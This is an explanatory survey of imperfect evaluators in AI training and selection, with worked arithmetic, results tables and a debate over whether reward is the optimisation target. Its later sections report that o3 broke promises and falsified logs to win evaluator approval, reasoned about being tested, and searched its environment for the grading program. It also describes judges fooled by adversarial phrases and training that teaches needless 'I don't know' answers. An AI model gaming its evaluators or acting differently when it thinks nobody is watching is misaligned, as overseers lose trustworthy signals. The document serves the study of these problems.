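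Even random errors can be harmful. One Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, although a − b was still 0.4. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to an exact test, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as having no false acceptances. With b = 0, every accepted proof is right, however small p is. A language model can write thousands of bad proofs for each good one, and the bad ones only add computing time, as errors did in the planner that used language-model heuristics. The people running the search must still exclude loopholes, such as a Lean command that lets a user leave part of a proof unfinished.

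The checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement, so someone has to make sure that the statement expresses what people meant. In one of the issues that Ma and colleagues formalised, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it had miscalculated the plot's boundaries. If the specification required only that every point lie inside the boundaries, a program that always returned an enormous box would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a proof of that. The specification also has to require that each side of the box touch a point, and Ma and colleagues included both conditions.

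Ma and colleagues wrote specifications of this kind for all 500 issues and looked for gaps in them. Each specification had to reject the original faulty code and most versions of the correct code that had one small mistake added deliberately. The researchers also used language models to try to construct wrong programs that would satisfy it. But they say nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. They also had to make assumptions about the code that each fix calls, and about how closely their formal version matched the actual Python program.

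Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of the issues when given a correct specification, compared with 85.0% without one. Having it write its own specification did not improve its results. 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour.

Mathematical benchmarks contain similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five of them, including formal statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that nobody could prove.

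Proof checkers still save people a great deal of work. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but the statement and its definitions are often short enough for an expert to read closely. The expert can then ignore the proof and check only whether the statement is the right one. This is harder for software, because a full description of the intended behaviour can be as complicated as the program.

### When a second test helps

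A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a generator is right 0.1% of the time, and a test accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, then 9% of accepted answers are right. Adding a second test with the same error rates raises that share to 91% if its errors are independent of the first test's, because only 0.01% of wrong answers pass both. The share rises to only 17% if the second test accepts half of the wrong answers that pass the first, and it stays at 9% if both tests make exactly the same mistakes.

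The overall accuracy of the second test can therefore be misleading. Developers need to know how often it accepts wrong answers that have passed the first test.

Similar tests tend to fail on the same answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Wu and colleagues warn that when the same model writes both a code patch and its tests, it may misread the issue the same way both times. Hiding the tests from the model until it has chosen a patch stops it from fitting the patch to them, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that affects both.

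Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's usual tests. Researchers ran all of the developers' other tests on these patches and found that 68 were wrong. They also compared each patched program with the reference solution on newly generated inputs. The two behaved differently for 260 patches, 215 of which the developers' tests had not caught. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since an issue may have several valid solutions.

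Extra tests also reject more right answers. If two independent tests each accept 90% of right answers, only 81% pass both. The loss can be much larger. In another experiment, a filter based on generated tests discarded four fifths of the patches that would have passed the benchmark, and fewer than half of those it kept were good.

A second test loses its independence if developers train against it too. One team trained a judge to resist phrases that had fooled it, which prevented the collapses they had seen before. But a new search found other phrases that made the improved judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

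An exact checker may take too many resources to use at every training step. Egashira and colleagues used one at some steps and their faulty checker at the others. Using the exact checker at every tenth step was enough to make training that would have plateaued merely slower to improve, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the word that triggered the faulty checker's error.

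### Checking the outputs that passed

Error rates measured before selection or training may not apply afterwards. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, using outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

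People can check the final test most directly by judging a random sample of the outputs it accepted. This estimates the share of right answers without anyone knowing p, a or b. If people examine 300 accepted outputs and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. With 30 outputs, the limit is about 10%. After further training, they need a new sample, because the model may have learned to make different mistakes.

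Human judgements aren't exact either. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five independent opinions on each. All five opinions agreed for 118 patches. The developers hadn't worked on the original projects, so they sometimes had to guess what the software was supposed to do. In the audit of 877 patches, researchers inspected 77 of those that behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting such cases as uncertain.

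A sample of accepted outputs can't reveal false rejections, so people also have to review some rejected ones. OpenAI did something similar for SWE-bench Verified. From the benchmark's 500 tasks, it picked 138 on which its models had given inconsistent results and had at least six experienced engineers review each. They found some tests that required a particular implementation and others that checked for things the issue had never mentioned. A correct patch could fail either kind. OpenAI chose these tasks because they seemed to have problems, so the results don't show how common such tests are in the whole benchmark.

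## Optimistic and pessimistic estimates, and limits on search

Checking accepted outputs by hand is slow, and for some outputs nobody has a reliable check. Developers can still change the estimates, or limit how hard the system searches for outputs with high estimates. Whether an estimate should err high or low depends mainly on whether anything will correct it later.

### Optimism with correction

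An admissible heuristic is optimistic because it never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. This keeps the cheapest path under consideration in A*, because some open state on that path always has an estimated total cost no higher than the path's true cost. The heuristic may greatly underestimate the cost from other states, such as the dead end in the small graph, but the error becomes apparent when A* expands them.

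Reinforcement learning can use the same logic when a system can try actions and observe real rewards. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines that each pay between 0 and 1 coin per play. An upper confidence bound adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payout, and the gambler plays the machine with the highest total. A common version is

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far on both machines and n is the number on this one. If machine A has paid 0.5 on average over 100 plays and machine B has paid 0.4 over 5 plays, the totals are 0.81 and 1.76, so the gambler plays B. The bonus shrinks with each play. If B keeps paying 0.4 on average, its total falls below A's after another 53 plays, and the gambler goes back to A.

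The R-max algorithm applies this idea to tasks with many states. Until the system has tried an action often enough in a given state, R-max plans as if that action earns the largest possible reward there. The plan either earns nearly as much as the best policy or soon leads to an action the system has rarely tried, and real experience replaces the assumption.

Both methods try some actions that turn out to be disappointing, because their estimates are optimistic. That is acceptable for a slot machine, but not for a robot that might drive off a ledge when it tries a new action. If no real reward ever arrives, the overestimate is never corrected. In best-of-n, the user receives the overrated answer, and the reward model will give it the same high score next time.

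### One choice with and without a check

Suppose option A has an estimated value of 10, give or take 1, and option B has an estimated value of 12, give or take 6. The true values always lie within these ranges. If an exact check is quick, checking B first makes sense, because B could be worth as much as 18 and A can't be worth more than 11. If B turns out to have a low value, the chooser takes A and has lost the time spent on one check.

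Without a check, a cautious chooser compares the lower ends of the ranges, 9 and 6, and takes A, which guarantees at least 9. But if B's error is as likely to be positive as negative, B is better on average. Taking A also risks a larger regret, since B might be worth 18 and A only 9, a difference of 9, while taking B can lose at most 5. Caution makes more sense if a result of 6 would be a disaster.

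The case for caution gets much stronger when there are many uncertain options. Suppose option A has an exact score of 10, and there are 100 other options, each worth 5, whose scores have errors spread evenly between −6 and 6. Each has a one-in-twelve chance of scoring above 10, so at least one almost certainly does, and picking the highest score then yields an option worth 5. Comparing lower bounds still picks A, because the other options score at most 11 and subtracting the maximum error of 6 gives them lower bounds of at most 5.

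### What a lower bound guarantees

Write R(x) for the true value of option x, and L(x) for a lower bound that never exceeds it. Let x* be the best option and x̂ the option with the highest lower bound. Then

R(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) ≥ L(x*)

The first step holds because L never exceeds R, and the second because x̂ has the highest L. Subtracting from R(x*) gives

R(x*) − R(x̂) ≤ R(x*) − L(x*)

The loss is therefore at most the best option's value minus its lower bound. With the 100 poor alternatives, the best option is A, which is worth at most 11 and has a lower bound of 9, so the loss can't exceed 2.

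If a chooser takes the option with the highest raw score, any overestimate of that option can also add to the loss, and choosing this way favours options with large overestimates. Choosing by a valid lower bound instead removes that part of the loss.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, prove a version of the earlier bound on the extra cost in A*. The loss there also depends only on how far the evaluator underrates the best option, because overestimating a path's cost makes the path look worse than it is. A* has a goal test for options that look too good, whereas an unchecked chooser needs L to be low enough at every option the search could reach.

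The guarantee is weak when the best option is also the least understood. A chooser that compares lower bounds will tend to stay with familiar options and may pass over a much better new one.

### Training heuristics to err on one side

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to replace large tables of exact distances for simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube. One table covers only the eight corner pieces, which have about 88 million positions. Solving the corners can't take more turns than solving the whole cube, so the distances in the table are admissible heuristics.

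Their networks assign a probability to each possible distance. Ordinary training rewards only the probability on the true distance, so it treats a guess one turn too high the same as a guess one turn too low. Futuhi and Sturtevant also reward probability on smaller distances, though less the further they are below the true one. They give no reward for larger distances. A small extra term favours the exact distance. The table compares average estimates, with the number of overestimates per million positions in parentheses. The compressed tables take up about as much memory as the networks and never overestimate.

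| Pieces | Exact table | One-sided training | Ordinary training | Compressed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 8.76 (0.3) | 8.76 (2,000) | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 7.45 (20) | 8.44 (14,000) | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.92 (90) | 7.46 (90,000) | 6.68 |

Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the rate of overestimates as around one in a million, which fits the corners but not the edges. Even for the corners, the network overestimates about 26 positions (0.3 per million), so it isn't strictly admissible. But the original table lists every position, so a program could find these exceptions and store them separately.

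Sahay's method, which penalises overestimates and then subtracts a safety offset, works for puzzles that have no such table. Sahay calls the offset conservative, but it can be too small because overestimates are measured against the number of random turns that scrambled the puzzle, which can be larger than the true distance. A cube scrambled with ten turns may be only six turns from the solution. An estimate of nine is then three turns too high, but the calculation doesn't count it as an overestimate.

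Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, has only 512 positions on a 3×3 grid, so Sahay could check them all. A network with ordinary training overestimated 13.48% of them, and one trained with the one-sided penalty overestimated none. On a 2×2 Rubik's Cube, with a limit of 1,000 expansions, A* solved 58% of the cubes using the one-sided network and 74% using the ordinary one. The solutions found with the ordinary network were on average only 0.03% longer than the shortest possible.

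The networks in these projects learn to underestimate cost, which makes their estimates optimistic. A learned reward measures value, so an underestimate is pessimistic, and an unchecked reward should err in that direction. A pessimistic reward is harder to train because nobody has a table of true values for summaries or conversations. Developers need another way to find where a reward model is likely to be wrong.

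### Several reward models instead of one

One approach is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models that differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. To combine the five scores, they compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

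Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5 points. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2. The second also ranks higher under the variance penalty with a multiplier of 0.5, which lowers the first answer's score from 3 to 1 and leaves the second's at 2.5.

As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the training comparisons and measured the final results. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels and up to 12,500 candidates, best-of-n overoptimised when it used the mean, but not when it used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels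 and about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it on its own.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human judgements. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, all on the same human choices. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

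Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors, and gave inflated scores to the answers the others scored highest. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better, though they take far more compute to train. But all the models still had some errors in common. Even with ensembles, a system trained to write factual summaries made them too short, one trained for summary quality made them too long, and an assistant trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

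The labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues added random errors to the labels, whereas people have consistent habits, such as preferring longer summaries, that every reward model can learn.

Comparisons fix only the differences between a reward model's scores, so one model's scores may all be 5 points higher than another's. The lowest of several models' scores then means little. To make the scores suitable for combining, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

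### Errors that every judge makes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and a hundred reduce it to 0.505σ². Adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.5σ², the variance with two independent judges. In one test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

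We can't tell from the judges' scores how large their shared error is. Suppose every judge gives a long answer 8 points. The answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and every judge may overrate long answers by 3. The judges' disagreement is zero in both cases. An ensemble's cautious score is therefore not a true lower bound, and the guarantee above doesn't apply to it. Finding the shared error requires some outside measure of quality.

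Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on school mathematics, with 32 candidate solutions per problem from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time. At least one candidate was right for 44 of the 120 test problems. Using all five judges inflated the winning score less than using a single judge and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Ranking candidates by their mean score across the judges selected a right solution for 12 problems. Ranking them by their lowest score did so for 13, which is no real difference, and none of the other rules clearly beat the mean.

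They also derive a valid limit on the error of the selected answer, using two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. In their test, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful limit, which they estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

Training puts more pressure on an ensemble than choosing among 32 candidates does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from the judgements of several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first and then declined while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. Training with a single evaluator led to the same late collapse, though the reward rose less smoothly.

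### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers can also limit how far selection or training moves a system from its base model, the language model they started with. The usual method subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance that Gao and colleagues used. This method depends on the base model behaving acceptably and on the learned reward being fairly accurate for outputs the base model often produces.

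The loss in performance depends on the size of the distance penalty. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, and this reduced performance considerably. When they used an ensemble's lowest score or penalised its variance, a distance penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a distance penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors. It also holds the system back where the reward model is right and a large change would be an improvement.

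Training can still favor a rare answer despite this penalty if the reward model overrates it enough. Suppose the base model gives some answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. If training makes the system give this answer every time, the average score rises by about 1,000. The divergence rises only to ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, so with a weight of 1 the gain far exceeds the penalty. The penalty works much better for moderate errors. If the reward model overrates the answer by 10 points, the system gives it only about 2% of the time at the best trade-off between score and penalty.

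Huang and colleagues use a penalty that grows faster. Let C be the average, over the new system's answers, of how many times more likely each answer has become. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the base model's answers, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

average size of the error after selection ≤ √C × ε

A penalty that grows with C therefore acts as a pessimistic estimate, because it subtracts more from the average score when the possible error is larger. Huang and colleagues subtract β(C − 1)/2. With β = 1, always giving the rare answer from the example would raise C to a million and the penalty to about 500,000. The best trade-off would be to give it about one time in 1,000.

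They apply this penalty without any training. Their program generates many candidates and gives each one the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where it sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.4, the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the program returns the best-scoring answer 75% of the time and the next one 25% of the time. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was under the base model, however many candidates there are.

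The method gives up some of the score to guarantee a floor on performance, which depends on β. Adding candidates may still make the result worse, but not below that floor. With the best β, and ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the upper bound on the loss by the same factor. With best-of-n and the best number of candidates, the same improvement reduces the bound only by a factor of 100. But the best β depends on the reward model's error and on how well the base model covers good answers, and developers usually don't know either.

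In the experiments, the cautious method showed a clear benefit mainly with weak reward models. With 8,192 candidates on school mathematics and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the base model, while the cautious method left it roughly unchanged (+0.9%, with an uncertainty of about the same size). With the largest reward model, best-of-n was slightly ahead, at 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the other differences were too small to be significant. Huang and colleagues used the best β for their own method but didn't tune the number of candidates for best-of-n, so using fewer candidates might have narrowed the gap.

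### Stopping early

Early stopping ends the search after fewer candidates or fewer training steps. It assumes that most of the improvement comes before the damage, and that somebody can tell when the damage begins. The learned reward doesn't show when that is. In the experiment with several evaluators, it kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The researchers saw the decline because the problems had an answer key, but they had designed their method for tasks without one.

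A small set of human-checked outputs can show roughly when to stop searching, but not the right stopping point for each prompt. The contrast Snell and colleagues found between easy and hard questions suggests that a single stopping point would be too late for some questions and too early for others.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would probably take. The system ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the distribution's probability, and draws one of those at random.

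This limits the expected harm even if the estimates are wrong. Keeping only a fraction q of the base distribution makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely and rules out the rest. Write p(x) for the base probability of action x and c(x) for its harm, which is never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(x)/q) × c(x) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

If actions drawn from the base distribution cause $1 of damage on average, drawing from the top 10% causes at most $10 on average, and drawing from the top 1% at most $100. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or how the evaluator misjudges them.

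The earlier example, in which one output in 1,000 was worth −5 but outscored every sound one, shows what this costs and gains.

| Fraction kept | Chance of a bad output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.18 |
| 3% | 3.3% | 1.39 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5.00 |

These averages don't depend on how many candidates the system generates, as long as there are enough to estimate the top fraction well. But best-of-n almost always returned a bad output with 10,000 candidates. The designer still has to choose q, and too small a value removes the protection. Even the best average in the table is below the 1.77 that best-of-100 reached with an exact test.

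Best-of-n limits harm similarly, because it makes any output at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. A quantilizer with the same limit gets a higher average score. If scores are normally distributed, a random choice from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with such a limit on harm.

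*GreaterWrong's Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a rough version for language models is easy to build. A program could generate 1,000 answers and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Huang and colleagues tested something similar in 2025. Their program also picks at random among high-scoring answers, but it is more likely to pick those with higher scores.

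The harder problem is finding a good base distribution. If ordinary actions already cause serious harm, a bound of ten times that harm does not make the quantilizer safe, and if good actions are extremely rare, the top 10% will contain mostly mediocre ones. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q at 10%, each choice can make a harmful action ten times as likely, so a disaster that requires five harmful actions in a row can become 100,000 times as likely. Choosing once among complete five-step plans would keep the factor at ten, but the base distribution would then have to produce good plans often enough to fill much of the top 10%.

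## Whether trained systems search for high scores

A quantilizer restricts a search for high scores, so it helps only systems that do such a search. A language model trained with a learned reward usually answers without such a search. If developers deleted the reward model after training, the language model would give the same answers as before.

A learned reward can affect behaviour in at least three ways. In best-of-n, a program scores the candidates and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the score to change a model's weights. The trained model may also make plans, which may or may not aim at a high score.

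### A criterion of choice and a training signal

In best-of-n, the score is the criterion of choice, so the results about unchecked evaluators, such as the winner's inflated score, apply directly.

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score was above average and less likely if it was below. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number for each possible answer, the average push on an answer is

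probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose the model gives a sound answer 10% of the time, and this answer scores 1 point above average, so the push toward it is 0.1. Another answer scores 1,000 points above average by mistake, but the model gives it only once in a billion tries. The push toward it is 0.000001, and a million training samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. A program that compared every possible answer would return the overrated one.

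With unlimited training, the overrated answer would eventually win here too. A real model's weights also affect many answers at once, so rewarding one answer makes similar ones more likely, and training can reach a rare mistake in small steps. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with both methods. But formulas based on the number of candidates don't carry over to training, which is affected mostly by errors the model can reach from what it already does.

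In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a language model answers a factual question or says "I don't know". It receives a reward of 1 if a judge accepts the answer, 0 if the judge rejects it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Suppose the model is right about a topic 80% of the time, but the judge accepts only half of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. Answering then earns 0.4 on average, which is less than 0.5, so training teaches the model to say "I don't know" about a topic it usually answers correctly, even if it has no information about the judge.

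Even an exact reward doesn't determine what a model learns to aim at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, because that led to the coin in training. The reward contained no error, but it could only score what the system did in training.

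### What reward reinforces

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, it was probably recognising and picking up rubbish at the time, so training strengthens those habits. It probably wasn't computing anything about the reward signal, so training gives it no particular tendency to seek that signal.

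A common objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that want high reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that correlated with reward. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce organisms whose main aim is to do so.

He limited the argument to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from its rewards, without explicitly planning how to obtain more reward. The writer Gwern still disagreed, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* records his view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

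One of Turner's premises is also weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward and evaluation before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about how a task is scored early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can have only one.

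### Choosing the best of all plans

Turner's other argument is about systems that do pursue high evaluations. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), written with Garrett Baker, he describes a design in which an actor proposes plans and an evaluator predicts, say, how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor aims for the highest possible evaluation, it will look for any plan that makes the evaluator return a high number, whether or not the plan would produce diamonds.

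The evaluator then has to avoid overrating any plan the actor could propose. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. If the evaluator mistakenly scores one in 10^15 of them above every good plan, there are 100,000 such plans, and an exhaustive search will choose one of them. A search that picks the best of 100 random plans would encounter one about once in ten trillion runs.

Turner compares two ways a mother might change a child who neglects school. She could make him want to work hard, or make him want her to judge that he is working hard. The results look the same at first. But if the child wants her good judgement, he finds easier ways to get it as he learns more about her.

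In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, his second essay on the subject, Turner concludes that this weakness comes from the design, not from alignment in general. He is about 95% confident that developers won't train an evaluator that is secure against an equally capable actor, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He would rather give the system the goal itself, and he doesn't object to using an evaluator to reward good behaviour during training. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the most promising may be mistaken, but she isn't looking for flaws in her own judgement.

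One reader objected that some evaluators are safe to maximise, such as one that gives a point only for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to real-world plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. The restriction to the real world is necessary because no input can fool the test for a solved Rubik's Cube, even though the test accepts solutions that nobody had in mind.

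### Replies to Turner

Generating several plans and picking the best works well, so one commenter on Turner's first essay expected that people might build such planners anyway, or that models might learn to plan this way internally. The commenter knew of no equally powerful substitute, so the remaining task is to find a goal that is safe to plan for. Turner answered that he had no way to keep the benefits of search without the risks. He objected to making high evaluations the goal, not to planning.

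Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that an AI that doesn't try to find the best plan would lose a fair fight, such as economic competition, against one that does. Turner thought the AI searching for the best plan would lose, because an exhaustive search spends effort finding deceptive plans and more effort resisting them.

Dai replied that a smaller search is still risky, since people consider few plans at a time and still fall for scams and join cults. Dai added that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

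Another commenter suggested choosing at random, with a bias towards high scores, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring option. Under the usual formula, softmax, the odds between two options are e raised to the difference in their scores. An option overrated by 10 points would be chosen over an equally good, correctly rated one 99.995% of the time, so the change helps only with small errors. Dai made the same point about an AI that rates staying switched on far above shutting down.

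An agent can evaluate ways of generating plans as well as the plans themselves. A program that scores every plan does not evaluate the consequences of choosing plans this way. One commenter wrote that an agent that did so would predict that the search will end with a plan that fools its evaluator, and would choose a different method.

This reply depends on the agent having some standard besides the score. If the agent aims only for a high score, a plan that fools the evaluator is a success. Even an agent that protects its own goal has no reason to correct a difference between that goal and what its designers wanted.

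Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued this last point in the discussion of *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. The mother might accidentally raise a child who values difficult work and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Developers who reward a system for making diamonds might also reward a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds, and end up with a system that plans to make pictures.

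Turner answered that imperfect values can still lead to good results. Shah accepted that a value can be missing a part without much harm, but a value aimed at the wrong thing would still direct everything the system plans. Turner's argument against exhaustively searching for high evaluations is convincing, but it doesn't show that developers can instil the right goal more easily than they can build a good evaluator.

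Steven Byrnes considers reinforcement learning combined with search a terrifying way to build highly capable AI. He expects such systems to maximise whatever reward the programmers wrote, including in ways nobody intended. If the reward is a learned model, he expects them to end up with strange inputs that the model overrates. He writes that a resourceful person paid to get high scores from a language-model judge, with years to practise, would probably develop a very good way of tricking it.

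Byrnes also answers the argument that trained systems don't literally maximise reward. He says a system with no concern for people can be dangerous even if it pursues something else or makes mistakes. He largely exempts language models because he thinks most of their behaviour still comes from imitating human text. But leading developers are greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, as Højmark and colleagues note, and this weakens the case for the exemption.

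### Evidence that models attend to their scoring

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a large group of AI agents seemed motivated mainly by an interest in how their evaluation was scored. Other researchers have studied how such an interest develops during training.

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the written reasoning of the company's o3 model at several points during reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about scoring or oversight in general also became more common, in both alignment and ability tests. The increase also appeared in a task where the reasoning stayed about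 the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

The model didn't always act differently when it reasoned more about scoring. In one task, it considered more and more possibilities about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* raises the objection that any capable language model will consider where its input probably came from, including the possibility that it came from a test. Such reasoning could simply be part of understanding a task. Better evidence would come from changing what a model believes about its evaluator and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

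Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with the same o3 training run. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described an evaluator that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise that as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

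| Point in training | Broke the promise, evaluator said to reward completion | Broke the promise, evaluator said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model thus mostly did what it believed the evaluator would reward, even when it believed that the company's leadership wanted the opposite. The evaluator's influence also tended to grow during training across 14 coding evaluations, which tested preferences such as quotation mark style. Results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

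Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat increased its average shift towards the evaluator's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on beliefs about the evaluator, and it counts against a broad reading of Turner's claim. But we can't tell from the experiment whether approval is the model's final goal or a means of protecting some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The experiment also doesn't show that the model compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score, because a simple habit of doing what the evaluator seems to want would produce the same result.

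The o3 results also come from versions without safety training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that the model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions during the same kind of training. According to a comment there, however, the released o3 scored lower.

Safety training may not remove the tendency, though. In a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about scoring fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the ability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model's motives improved or it just stopped writing this reasoning down. In another task, where a high score would block the model's deployment, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

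### What a planning model aims at

If a trained model plans to win its evaluator's approval, it could exploit the evaluator's errors, much as a direct search for high scores can. It could even exploit an error that never came up in training, because it can reason about what the evaluator is likely to check. More training against the same evaluator won't reveal the problem as long as the intended behaviour is also what wins approval. The model's behaviour in training is a poor guide to what it will do when it believes that nobody is scoring it.

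If the model plans for something other than a high score, such as reaching the right-hand end of a level, the reward model's errors affect its behavior only through their effect on its training. Correcting the reward model afterwards doesn't change that behavior unless developers also train the model again. The model can still misjudge plans, and the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to choose one that it overrates.

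An exact test of the finished work protects the user from a wrong answer whatever the model was aiming at, but it doesn't check what the model did along the way. Late in training, o3 sometimes searched its working environment for the program it assumed would score it. A test that only checks whether the final code is correct would not detect this.
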